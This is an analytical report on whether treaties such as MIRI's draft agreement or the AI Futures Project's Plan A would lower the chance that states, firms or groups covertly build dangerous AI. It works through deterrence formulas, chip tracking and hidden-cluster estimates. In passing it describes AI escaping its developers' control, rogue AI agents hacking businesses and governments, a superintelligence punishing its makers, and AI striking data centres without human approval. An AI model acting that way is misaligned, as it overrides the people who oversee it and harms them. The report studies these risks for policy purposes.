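# Would an international agreement reduce the chance that an independent actor builds dangerous AI? How to estimate and compare the probabilities

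## What exactly is being estimated?

Several groups have proposed an international agreement to limit the development of advanced AI, much as governments limit nuclear weapons. They fear that AI systems well beyond human ability could escape control and cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction, and they doubt that any country will hold back alone while its rivals go on. A standing objection is that somebody would build the dangerous system anyway, because one state could sign and cheat, another could stay out, and a company or an armed group could ignore the treaty. Some of the people building AI reason the same way about their own work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) reports that Elon Musk has indicated he takes part in the race because it would happen even without him. The paper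 is a draft treaty with commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants a halt.

The objection depends on a probability, usually described as "the chance of a rogue actor". That phrase doesn't define a specific probability until the speaker says who builds the system, what it can do, by what date, and under which rules and checks.

The estimate depends on how capable an AI must be to count as dangerous. MIRI's draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, where a FLOP is one arithmetic operation and the total measures the size of the run. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, about 30 models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the proposed limit, by 2025, and GPT-4 was the first. If "dangerous AI" meant any model over the limit, the chance of someone building it would be 100%, because companies did so years ago. Scher and colleagues set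 the limit low on purpose, since nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous capabilities, so a laboratory could break the treaty without making anything dangerous. If the term means superintelligence, which they define as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, nobody has built it yet. Dangerous AI is better defined as AI above the level of capability at which the person giving the estimate expects catastrophe to be possible, and that person has to state the level.

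The date matters because small yearly risks add up. With a steady 2% chance a year (an invented figure), the total chance is about 18% after ten years and about 45% after thirty. Assuming a steady rate also understates the risk, because researchers keep finding methods that reach the same capability with less computing power (algorithmic progress), so the number of actors who could build dangerous AI grows over time.

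How much a pause would delay dangerous AI depends on its rules and checks. Scher and colleagues guess that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They expect the next closest actor would need a couple of years, about four times as long, if the United States and China paused together but enforced nothing on anyone else. They add that it is unclear how far today's best models are from superintelligence.

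### Who might build it

An independent actor is a state, company or group that builds AI without the permission and safeguards that an agreement would require. Many writers say "rogue actor", but the press also uses "rogue" for AI programs that escape their developers' control. The "rogue agents" in BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, for instance, are programs that tried to hack businesses and governments. This report is about the builders, who fall into four classes.

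1. Member states that cheat in secret. Such a state signs the agreement and then runs or shelters a prohibited project, known as a covert project. It has money, engineers and territory, and its main problem is that inspectors and foreign intelligence services are looking for it.
2. States that never joined, or that left. They have no need to hide from inspectors. What holds them back is a shortage of chips, or pressure from the members.
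3. Companies, or staff inside them, who act without their government's knowledge. Ordinary domestic law reaches them, provided the government wants to apply it.
4. Criminal or terrorist groups. They have promised nothing to anyone, and they would have to buy, rent, smuggle or steal what they need.

Some cases are hard to classify. A company that its government quietly protects belongs with the cheating states. A member that withdraws, which the MIRI draft allows on twelve months' notice, moves from the first class to the second. A terrorist group might steal a finished model and strip out its safeguards without training anything, so a forecaster has to say whether that counts as building.

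A single percentage for all four classes of actor leaves out most of what a negotiator would want to know. An agreement with good domestic licensing could bring the chance that a company builds dangerous AI close to zero without reducing the chance that a hostile state outside the agreement does.

### Two events under one name

Two people can agree on the capability, the date and the rules and still be estimating different probabilities, because "someone builds it anyway" can describe two events. The first is that anyone, including today's leading companies, builds dangerous AI without the required safeguards. The second is that someone other than the leading developers and their governments does so. The first event includes the second, so the second can't be more probable.

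Suppose, with invented numbers, that over some period the leading developers have a 50% chance of building dangerous AI without safeguards, and that everyone else together has an independent 5% chance. The chance that anyone does it is then 1 − (0.50 × 0.95), or 52.5%. Now suppose a treaty cuts the leaders' chance to 10% and has no effect on outsiders. The chance that anyone does it falls to 1 − (0.90 × 0.95), or 14.5%, but the chance that an outsider does it is still 5%.

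So a critic can say that the treaty did nothing about rogue actors, a supporter can say that it cut the danger by almost three quarters, and both are arithmetically correct. Among the cases where dangerous AI appears, the share involving outsiders rises from roughly one in ten without the treaty to about one in three with it, even though outsiders have become no more dangerous. Someone who pictures the treaty failing will naturally picture an outsider, and may mistakenly conclude that the treaty created the problem.

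The first event also needs a definition that applies with or without the agreement. If there is no agreement, nobody can break it, and a company that legally rushes to build AI is not a rogue in the usual sense. The probabilities can be compared only if "required safeguards" means, in both cases, the safeguards the agreement would demand.

### Four enforcement regimes

A conditional probability is the chance of an event given that something else is true. A forecaster might picture 100 equally likely courses of history up to 2040. A verified agreement is in force in 20 of them, and somebody builds dangerous AI without safeguards in 3 of those 20. Somebody also does so in 32 of the 80 without an agreement. The chance given an agreement is therefore 3 out of 20, or 15%, and the chance given no agreement is 32 out of 80, or 40%. In symbols, P(built | agreement) = P(built and agreement) / P(agreement)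 = 0.03 / 0.20 = 0.15.

The chance that there will be an agreement and that someone builds dangerous AI despite it is 3%. Comparing that figure with the 40% would greatly overstate the treaty's effect. The gap between 40% and 15% isn't necessarily caused by the treaty either, because governments may sign only in the cases where they are already frightened and careful.

"Given an agreement" is still too loose, because agreements differ in what stands behind them. The enforcement regime is the set of rules, checks and penalties actually in force, as distinct from the text that governments signed. Four of them cover most of the debate:

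1. No agreement. States may have their own laws and export controls, but none has undertaken to another to limit its AI.
2. An unverified agreement. States have made promises and nobody can check them.
3. A verified agreement among the main AI states. Verification means the methods by which parties check that others keep the rules. Non-members go on as they like.
4. A verified agreement that the members also enforce against non-members, for example by cutting off chips, by sanctions or, at the extreme, by force.

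A treaty with an inspection clause belongs under unverified agreements if its members turn the inspectors away at the gate.

### Two proposals in detail

MIRI's Technical Governance Team published its draft in November 2025. The agreement is designed to be verified and to reach non-members as well. The United States and China would start it and sit on an Executive Council that decides unanimously, and other countries would join later. A technical body under the Council would handle daily tracking and inspection.

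The core of the agreement is a set of compute thresholds. Training runs below 10²² FLOP are unrestricted. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer must report its code, data and expected FLOP, and needs approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site, who watch the run and can have it paused. The agreement forbids training above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training (further training of an existing model) above 10²³. The ban would immediately cover training at a scale developers have already reached. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

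Most of the checking concerns chips, because inspectors can find hardware more easily than software. The draft counts chips in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. States must move any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents into a monitored facility. According to MIRI, a cluster of that size cost roughly $500,000 in 2025 and is about what a well-funded university laboratory owns. The technical body would also monitor the factories that make AI chips and approve each sale or transfer. A facility that cannot show what its chips are doing must close.

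Limits on computing power become less effective as methods improve, so the draft also restricts research on more efficient AI chips, ways of spreading a training run over many sites, and methods that would sharply raise the capability of general-purpose systems or cut the computing power they need. Interviews and protected whistleblowers would help to enforce these restrictions. Medical diagnosis and other narrow applications stay legal.

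Penalties start with extra monitoring and the surrender of hardware, then escalate to sanctions. As a last resort, the draft allows narrow cyber or military attacks on a facility that is developing superintelligence, whether or not the state concerned has signed. But if the Council has two members and must be unanimous, either could presumably block a finding against itself. The other would then have to rely on the article that lets states act on their own credible evidence, so enforcement between the two founders would depend on what each is willing to do to the other.

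Plan A starts with the same two countries but takes a different course. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, released it in July 2026. The plan is a year-by-year story up to 2040 in which the United States makes only good decisions and everyone else pursues their own interests. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text but speaks only for himself, describes it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

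In the story, the United States and China first take joint control of the supply of new chips by having the few companies and factories that make them sell only to licensed customers. They then locate the existing chips, using customer records and the size of large data centres. The project estimates that this would account for 98.5% of them. Finally, all these chips go into licensed data centres that each side may audit. The monitoring equipment for those centres does not exist yet, and Alexander writes that it would take one or two years to prepare.

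MIRI's draft stops general AI progress until researchers know how to build superintelligence safely, possibly for decades. Plan A lets progress continue under a capability ceiling that both countries raise together. The existing companies keep training models, speeding up in the early 2030s, until the two governments pause development in the mid-2030s, when AI is about as capable as the most gifted humans. The governments then use those systems, confined to guarded data centres, to work on making stronger ones safe. Plan A aims for results within a decade or two, partly because it expects the deal to decay.

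This makes it hard to compare forecasts about the two proposals. A secret laboratory that trained a model as good as the best of 2026 would be far over MIRI's limit. Under Plan A, the same model in the mid-2030s would be well behind those that licensed companies run openly. "The chance of a violation" therefore refers to different levels of capability in the two cases, and the figures are comparable only if both forecasts use the same fixed level.

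The two proposals also seem to disagree about outsiders. Scher and colleagues think an agreement between the United States and China would fail within a few years without global enforcement. Astral Codex Ten calls the participation of other countries a nice gesture that "isn't strictly necessary", because none of them can do much with AI. I suspect much of this disagreement comes from the chips.

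If the United States and China control every relevant factory, they are already enforcing their agreement on non-members, who cannot buy what they need. On that reading, Plan A falls between a verified agreement among the main AI states and one that also covers non-members.

### What governments have agreed so far

Nothing like either proposal is in force. As far as public documents and press reports show, no governments had agreed by the end of November 2026 to a binding limit on AI development or to a system for checking each other's AI work.

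In late September, the United States and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to both governments' statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The American statement uses "Super Intelligence" as President Trump does, to mean AI in general, not the superintelligence that MIRI wants to ban. In mid-November the incident channel was not yet working, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

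Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Shenzhen, and on 20 November Trump told reporters that they had agreed on "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would contain, when negotiations would start or how the two countries would apply them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders want a human involved in any major military operation that uses AI, but VOA notes that no written statement from the talks includes this. Trump has also said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

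The Paris declaration of 9 November 2026 is more specific but has weaker backing. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states as signatories, among them France, Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. The developers pledge to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, to support independent evaluation where appropriate, and to keep the ability to shut their systems down, including during training. Governments pledge to protect whistleblowers, and all signatories pledge to share information on serious incidents. The declaration does not limit capabilities, provide for inspections by other states or set penalties. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA says it lacks teeth. The United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed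 when BetaKit covered the launch.

Twenty-nine states signed an AI treaty in Shanghai in July 2026, founding the World AI Cooperation Organization. Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* gives the later number of signatories as 38 and the date of entry into force as 26 November. The organization promotes the exchange of technology and experience, joint research, and the use of AI in industry and medicine. A committee of the UN General Assembly also adopted a Russian resolution with similar aims, by 79 votes to 57 with 42 abstentions. According to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026), it calls for wider access to AI for developing countries and warns against monopoly. Those positions would be hard to reconcile with a treaty that rations chips. The full Assembly was due to consider the resolution in December.

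By the classification above, the world has no agreement on who may build what, and the Paris signatories have an unverified agreement on disclosure and reporting. The United States already restricts chips without a treaty. On 16 November it again tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The same week, the State Department announced that the United States and nine partners would work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology. These measures already do some of what a treaty would do to outsiders, so an estimate of the treaty's effect should count only what the treaty would add.

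## How could an agreement lower the chance, and how could it raise it?

Building dangerous AI takes chips, skilled people and working methods, and an agreement can make all of them harder to get. Chips are the easiest to withhold because so few firms make them. MIRI says in a reply to critics that American companies, mainly Nvidia, design most AI chips, and that the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes almost all the processors in a couple of plants. It adds that only the Dutch firm ASML builds the machines that etch them, and that three companies dominate the market for the memory they need. Member countries that control those firms can stop them from supplying outsiders, whose existing chips will slowly wear out.

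People and ideas can cross borders, so MIRI's draft agreement would forbid members' citizens and firms to fund, host, teach, equip or publish banned research anywhere in the world. Researchers who moved abroad to continue it would risk arrest. Former AI developers would get funded jobs in safer research, so a foreign project would have to pay more to hire them. But nobody can withdraw a method that is already public, so these rules would mostly affect future discoveries.

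An agreement also makes hidden work easier to recognise. Today a building full of AI chips is ordinary. Under MIRI's draft, any undeclared cluster above the size limit would break the rules, so inspectors wouldn't have to prove what its chips compute. Scher and colleagues propose looking for such clusters through supply records, electricity use, intelligence work and whistleblowers. Finding a project early matters because stopping a half-built data centre is easier than containing a finished model, which is a file that staff can copy.

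### When does cheating pay?

A government considering a covert project weighs what it might gain against what it might lose. Let d be the probability that the project is detected, G the gain if it isn't, and L the loss if it is, with both G and L measured relative to complying with the agreement. The expected gain from cheating is (1 − d)G − dL, which is positive when G > d(G + L). An agreement therefore deters the government only if d > G/(G + L).

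If the gain and the loss are both 10, inspectors need a more than 50% chance of finding the project to deter it. If the loss is 90, a chance above 10% is enough. In theory, severe penalties can therefore make up for weak inspection. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* applies this logic to a coalition of mid-sized countries that would try to deter even the superpowers. According to eva b's summary on the forum LessWrong, the penalties escalate from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, embargoes and finally complete economic isolation.

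In the formula, detection always leads to punishment, but members may detect a violation and do nothing. Let q be the probability that they impose the penalty after detecting a violation, and suppose that a cheat who escapes the penalty keeps the gain. Then dq replaces d. With G = 10 and L = 90, lowering q from 100% to 20% raises the required detection probability from 10% to 50%.

The formula predicts little deterrence for some actors and can be wrong about others. An armed group with no trade to lose and no fear of prison has an L near zero, so even near-certain detection won't deter it. Other actors misjudge d, and they act on their own estimate. If a government believes the chance of detection is 5% when it is actually 40%, it may go ahead even though the formula, using the true chance, predicts that it won't. Intelligence services make this error more likely when they hide how much they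 can detect.

An actor who expects success to put it beyond punishment is the hardest to deter. If superintelligence brings overwhelming military power, others cannot punish a cheat they discover after the project has finished. So d must be the probability of discovery while others can still stop the work. The prize may also be far larger than any penalty. With G = 1,000 and L = 90, deterrence needs a detection probability of about 92%. MIRI accepts that a state which thinks it can finish first may rush to do so.

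Some deterrence might exist without any agreement. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines a forecast by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that great powers will sabotage or bomb a rival's data centres to stop it from reaching superintelligence alone. If they are right, L is already well above zero, and an agreement mainly adds a clear limit and inspectors who can show that somebody has exceeded it.

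### Could the AI punish the cheat?

Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, proposes a way to deter an actor who expects to win and escape the consequences. He wants companies and countries to agree publicly that anyone who breaks an AI agreement should lose more than they gained. Unusually, the enforcer would be the future superintelligence, which would probably learn of this norm from its training data. If it shared ordinary human values, it would recognise treachery and either refuse to reward its makers or punish them.

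If the penalty L is only slightly larger than the gain G, deterrence still requires a detection probability of nearly 50%. Manheim's proposal adds a second risk for the cheat after the project succeeds. Let r be the chance that the finished AI enforces the norm, and P the penalty it imposes. A cheat the inspectors miss now expects (1 − r)G − rP instead of G. This is negative when r > G/(G + P), which is the same deterrence condition with the AI in place of the inspectors. The cheat then expects to lose even if d is zero.

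But the cheat chooses how to train the AI, and so has considerable control over r. Manheim concedes that an AI might obey its makers and ignore outside norms, but replies that such a system would be untrustworthy and so a disaster for the makers themselves. That seems doubtful, since a government might want an AI that obeys it and ignores foreign treaties. The threat might also lead cheats to train respect for norms out of their systems, which would make those systems more dangerous for everyone else. Still, the declaration would take little effort, and Manheim claims only that it would shift incentives slightly.

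### Less reason to race

So far the formula has given keeping the rules a value of zero, but a government that suspects its rival of cheating will expect to lose something by complying. If C is the expected loss from being overtaken, cheating is the better choice when (1 − d)G − dL > −C, so deterrence needs d > (G + C)/(G + L). With G = 10, L = 90 and C = 30, the required detection probability rises from 10% to 40%. An agreement that convinces both sides that the other has stopped brings C back towards zero. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* presents this as the basic idea of Plan A, in which both countries can take their time over safety without fearing that the other will race ahead.

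The case of the physicist Joseph Rotblat shows how much a mistaken C can matter. In 1939 he realised that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction, and he vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues and set off the British project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses this story as an example of one person deciding for everyone.

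Plan A would also weaken the commercial motive by making companies publish their research. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a defence by one of the plan's authors, argues that a company has less reason to seek a breakthrough if its competitors can copy it at once. Many researchers would still have a motive, because they want to make discoveries whether or not the discoveries are profitable.

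### Fewer actors deciding separately

Even actors who want only the common good can produce a bad result if each decides alone. Bostrom and his co-authors call this the unilateralist's curse. If each of n actors independently goes ahead with probability p, the chance that all hold back is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

In their model, several actors each estimate the value of some initiative, with random errors, and an actor proceeds if its own estimate is positive. Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Each actor then has about a 16% chance of wrongly judging the initiative worthwhile. The chance that at least one does so is 29% with two actors, about 50% with four and 82% with ten. The chance rises even though no actor is greedy or biased, because the most optimistic actor decides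 for everyone and a larger group is likely to contain a more optimistic one.

An agreement can reduce n by giving the decision to a common authority. An earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) points out that national and international laws often do this. Even a rule that the tallest person decides would remove the curse, because only one person's error would count. If an agreement replaced ten developers with two governments that could each still go ahead alone, and p stayed the same, the chance of a mistaken launch would fall from 82% to 29%.

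Real actors are not independent, however. If all ten developers trust the same evidence and make the same mistake, reducing their number achieves much less. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that developers could also correct for the curse themselves. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that, under one set of assumptions, each of four actors should go ahead only if they estimate the initiative's value at more than +1, rather than more than zero. But a developer who says somebody else will build the system anyway does the opposite, treating other people's willingness as a reason to go ahead.

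*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* notes that Bostrom and his co-authors concede that history does not clearly favour conformity. This weakens the case for a general rule of deferring to the group, but less so where one mistake could be irreversible, because that is where the curse does the most damage.

The same arithmetic applies to vetoes. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the UN Security Council, where each of the five permanent members has one. Suppose an agreement let each member of its governing council block enforcement, and each had an independent 20% chance of doing so wrongly. A council of two would wrongly block enforcement 36% of the time, and a council of five 67% of the time. Offering another state a veto might persuade it to join, but it would also make deadlock more likely.

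### A larger prize for the only cheat

Successful cheating is more valuable when everyone else complies. In an open race, the first company to reach dangerous AI may have rivals a few months behind. If the others have stopped, a secret project could have no rivals for years. Raising G from 10 to 40 while L stays at 90 increases the detection probability needed to deter cheating from 10% to 31%. Leicht's *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* objects to the middle-power coalition partly because any member would stand to gain a great deal by defecting.

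MIRI replies that a cheat with few chips would progress slowly and would probably be discovered and sabotaged before it finished. Plan A reduces the reward for cheating in another way, because licensed companies keep advancing and a secret project has to overtake them. But it also helps the cheat by requiring companies to publish their new algorithms, including those that the governments then judge too dangerous to use. *Five counterintuitive insights* puts the chance that a covert project overtakes those in the deal, or comes close enough to force the members to act, at around 20% in the first ten years.

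### Work that moves to non-members

Restrictions at home can push AI work abroad, as MIRI's reply to its critics acknowledges. Few people can advance the most capable AI, so even a handful of emigrants could considerably strengthen a foreign programme. A member state could secretly set up a laboratory in a country that inspectors cannot enter. Foreign companies without safety costs could also undercut companies that have them, and those companies would then lobby their governments to leave the agreement or not to join.

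MIRI would counter this displacement with the rules against assisting banned research and with import bans on AI services from non-members. It would also offer poorer countries technical help and supervised access to the coalition's computers if they join. Displacement would then raise the overall chance only if the destination had enough chips for the relocated researchers to work with. Researchers without enough chips could still look for methods that need fewer, though MIRI thinks a chip-poor state would take many years to cancel the coalition's advantage this way. The threat of arrest would also do little to deter a researcher who never intends to go home.

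### Secrecy and safety checks

A covert project hides from safety auditors as well as from arms inspectors, and its staff cannot ask outsiders to look for mistakes. By pushing projects into secrecy, an agreement could therefore make dangerous AI less likely to appear but more likely to cause a catastrophe if it does. With invented numbers, if there is a 40% chance of a project without an agreement, and a 30% chance that such a project ends in disaster, the overall risk is 12%. If an agreement cuts the chance of a project to 15%, but secrecy raises the chance that it ends in disaster to 90%, the overall risk rises slightly to 13.5%.

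Legal laboratories face a related problem, because locking down their research keeps it from cheats and also from critics. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, nonetheless welcomes the plan's openness on the ground that people cannot judge AI without open, reproducible science. *Five counterintuitive insights* offers rough personal estimates of the trade-off:

| Policy on research | Share of AI progress that covert projects could use | Share of safety-relevant information open to the wider world |
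|---|---|---|
| Publish almost all code and algorithms | 38% | 90% |
| Let selected auditors see everything and publish edited reports | 24% | 40% |
| Keep researchers and auditors isolated | 7% | 0% |

Plan A favours a high degree of openness. It argues that covert projects would have too few chips to make good use of what they learn, so its case for openness depends on the chip controls working.

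### Stockpiles and collapse

A broken agreement could leave the world worse off than no agreement. Tom Davidson makes this case against Plan A in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. The plan pauses software progress from about 2030 but lets data centre construction continue, so computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Davidson compares this build-up to stacking dry wood beside a fire that has only just been contained.

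An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the computing power would make it about five times faster. If computing power had grown a hundredfold by the time an agreement collapsed in 2033, the explosion would be about 25 times faster than without the agreement. After a collapse in 2040, it would be about 600 times faster, and a process that might have taken a year could take less than a day. More companies and countries would also own enough chips to start one, which raises n in the formula for the unilateralist's curse.

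The extreme speeds are doubtful. One reader of the LessWrong copy of *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argued in a comment that some experiments take a week however many chips are available, so fitting a year into a day would mean avoiding almost every such delay on the first attempt. This objection weakens the figure of 600 much more than it weakens the general worry.

Plan A's main safeguard is "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would stop unless they kept receiving coded permission from the other country. If either country broke the deal, the other could destroy the violator's data centres.

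Davidson doubts that the victim would notice a violation and act within days, and he doubts even more that it would choose to act. Fear of retaliation deters nuclear attacks, but here it would also deter the victim from punishing a violation. If the United States broke the deal and China destroyed the American data centres, China would expect to lose its own. Both countries would then fall back on reserves that match their holdings before the deal. By Davidson's figures, China would go from about half as much computing power as the United States to a tenth, so q could be very low. He suggests letting AI systems carry out the strikes without human approval, which would require great trust in those systems.

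The plan's defenders accept the stockpile because governments can guard chips more easily than ideas, and because spare computing power lets companies use safer but less efficient methods. Davidson would instead start by freezing hardware and letting software advance slowly, though he admits that software leaks to covert projects more easily. MIRI's draft restricts both hardware and software. It also requires a state that withdraws to help disable its chip clusters over twelve months, but a state that leaves in order to race has a strong reason to refuse. According to Zvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the AI Futures Project rejects a full shutdown partly because it expects such an agreement to be unstable.

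*Five counterintuitive insights* cites a co-author's estimate of about a 50% chance that an international slowdown breaks down or seriously degrades within ten years. Whether an agreement would still lower the risk depends on what happens after a collapse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of someone building dangerous AI by a given date is 40% without an agreement, 5% if the agreement holds and 60% if it collapses. A 50% chance of collapse then gives an overall chance of 32.5%, which is still lower than without an agreement. But if the stockpile raises the chance after a collapse to 90%, the overall chance becomes 47.5%, which is higher than without one.

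## How much computing power could a member state hide, and would it be found?

A government that wants to cheat needs chips that inspectors don't know about, and must keep them hidden while it uses them. The detection probability d in the deterrence formula therefore depends on how many chips the government hides, how it spreads them over sites, and how much access other members have to its territory. Nobody has measured d for AI, but several people have estimated how large a hidden stock could be, and their figures are closer than they first appear.

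### Counting the missing chips

Because few factories make AI chips, an investigator can start with the number produced and subtract the chips that have known owners or have broken. The remaining chips might be hidden.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates how large a hidden cluster could be, using public data from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware. Epoch counts 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide and has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes about 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of this remainder too. That would leave roughly a million chips, which they treat as an approximate limit on the largest hidden cluster.

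They probably mean H100-equivalents by "chips", not physical chips, though they don't specify. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) implies that China had acquired about 1.2 million H100-equivalents legally or from its own factories by the end of 2025, which is close to the 1.1 million here.

The limit of a million covers only chips whose owners are unknown, and a chip with a known owner can still be hidden. Epoch has located the buildings that house about 3 million of the 20.2 million chips, or 15%. It was looking for large sites and used only public sources, so a government with inspectors and spies should do much better. Still, a well-known company could keep some of its chips at a secret site with its government's help. Those chips would count as traced, so the limit would not include them. This case is more worrying for a treaty than chips with unknown owners, because a member state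 that cheats could use its own companies' chips. An agreement can deal with it by making each owner declare its sites and letting inspectors count the chips there.

Small errors also matter when one large number is subtracted from another. If the production total were wrong by 2%, the remainder would be wrong by about 400,000 chips. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors could film production lines and count components at each stage. This should keep the error small for new chips, but it can't be done for chips that have already been made.

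Some of the unexplained million chips may have failed, and an investigator should subtract only those, not every failed chip worldwide. If 3% of all chips had failed, an invented figure, that would be about 600,000 worldwide. Most of those would have known owners, and only about 30,000 would be among the unexplained chips. Inspectors would also want to see the dead chips, since otherwise an owner could report working chips as broken.

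### Comparing the estimates

Aaron Scher, the first author of MIRI's draft, guesses that inspectors would miss between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents under the agreement he proposes, though he says nobody knows. A state would have hidden some of these before the agreement began. Others might be ordinary chips, such as gaming processors, gathered in large numbers and adapted, though he thinks inspectors would easily notice this. He expects the hidden stock to shrink as chips burn out but knows of no good estimate of how long that takes.

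In its supplement to Plan A on covert projects, the AI Futures Project considers a narrower case, in which China competently diverts chips starting a year before the deal and the United States competently carries out Plan A's policies. The project estimates that China could then obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation, and it puts an 80% chance on the true figure lying in that range.

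The table's last column compares these figures using a world stock of 20.2 million H100-equivalents for the present-day estimates. For the estimates from Plan A, it uses 200 million, roughly what Plan A's story assumes for the start of 2029.

| Estimate | Regime assumed | What it measures | Figure | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher, for MIRI | Verified agreement with chip tracking | Computing power that inspectors miss | 10,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents | 0.05% to 2.5% of the world stock |
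| AI Futures, 80% interval | Plan A, competently executed | What China could divert without unambiguous US evidence | 0.1% to 1.4% of world AI computing power | 200,000 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents |
| AI Futures, reported median | The same | The same diversion, before allowing for detection | 1.5 million H100-equivalents | 0.75% |
| AI Futures, in the story | The same | What the covert project has in one branch | About 500,000 H100-equivalents | 0.25% |
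| Koopmanschap and Barten | No agreement, public records only | Chips that would remain without a known owner | About 1 million chips | 5% |

The top of the AI Futures range is many more chips than the top of Scher's, mostly because Plan A is set at a later date, when it assumes the world has about ten times as many chips. Applied to today's stock, the AI Futures estimate of 0.1% to 1.4% would be about 20,000 to 280,000 chips, which is entirely within Scher's range. The two groups therefore expect leakage of a similar order despite having very different plans, although neither has tested its expectation against a real inspection system. The million chips in the last row are a larger share of the stock, as expected, because they are what remains before any treaty gives inspectors new powers.

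AI Futures' median of 1.5 million is the middle of its interval if the world stock is 200 million, so the two are consistent. A member of AI Futures said the median is "before accounting for detection". Since the interval already excludes diversions that would give the United States unambiguous evidence, this presumably refers to the chance of finding the covert project later, once it is running. The 500,000 figure is an assumption for one branch of the story and is only a third of the median. Using it as AI Futures' central estimate would make the covert project look weaker than the forecasters expect, unless it can be shown that later detection accounts for the difference.

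All these figures also depend on when a state starts preparing to cheat. Before the agreement, there are no inspectors and buying chips breaks no treaty. The AI Futures estimate allows one year of preparation, but negotiations could easily take longer, and the parties would know an agreement was coming. For scale, Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025 despite American export controls.

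### Where the 98.5% comes from

Astral Codex Ten cites the same supplement for the estimate that Plan A would account for 98.5% of existing chips. The figure seems to come from the unfavourable end of the interval, since 100% minus 1.4% is 98.6%. At the favourable end, the United States would account for 99.9%. So 98.5% is cautious but not guaranteed. If the forecasters split the remaining 20% evenly between the two sides of their interval, they give a 10% chance that China could obtain more than 1.4%.

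The supplement's interval is a share of the world's computing power, so it doesn't support the post's claim that the United States could be confident that at least 98.5% of China's chips are in data centres that Americans can audit. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled computing power is 660,000 H100-equivalents, which it puts at roughly a third of China's total. That gives China about 2 million, or a tenth of the 20.2 million in the world. If China still had a tenth when the deal began, 1.4% of world computing power would be 14% of China's, and the Americans would be auditing only 86% of what China had.

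The share of the world's chips is more useful for judging whether a secret project could overtake everyone else, but the share of China's chips is better for judging whether China has complied. On that measure, 86% would be hard to present to a suspicious legislature as near-complete verification.

A similar-sounding figure comes from the same camp. In their summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99% of AI-relevant computing power sits in large data centres that owners could declare. This describes where chips are when nobody has a reason to hide them, so we can't infer from it how many a government could move if it had a reason to.

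### What a site gives away

Even without chip records, inspectors can look for the building that houses the chips. AI chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so a site needs a large power supply and a way to get rid of the heat. Koopmanschap and Barten work out how these signs weaken as the site gets smaller, assuming for this analysis that nobody is trying to hide it.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Continuous power | Cooling equipment visible outside | What else looks like it |
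|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant, odd on a building of about 2,000 m² | An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres, plus smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled units like those on hospitals and supermarkets | Between about 1,300 and 30,000 data centres, plus hotels and cold stores |
| 100 | About 100 kW | Ordinary air conditioning; the whole site fits in a 12-metre container | Millions of ordinary commercial customers |

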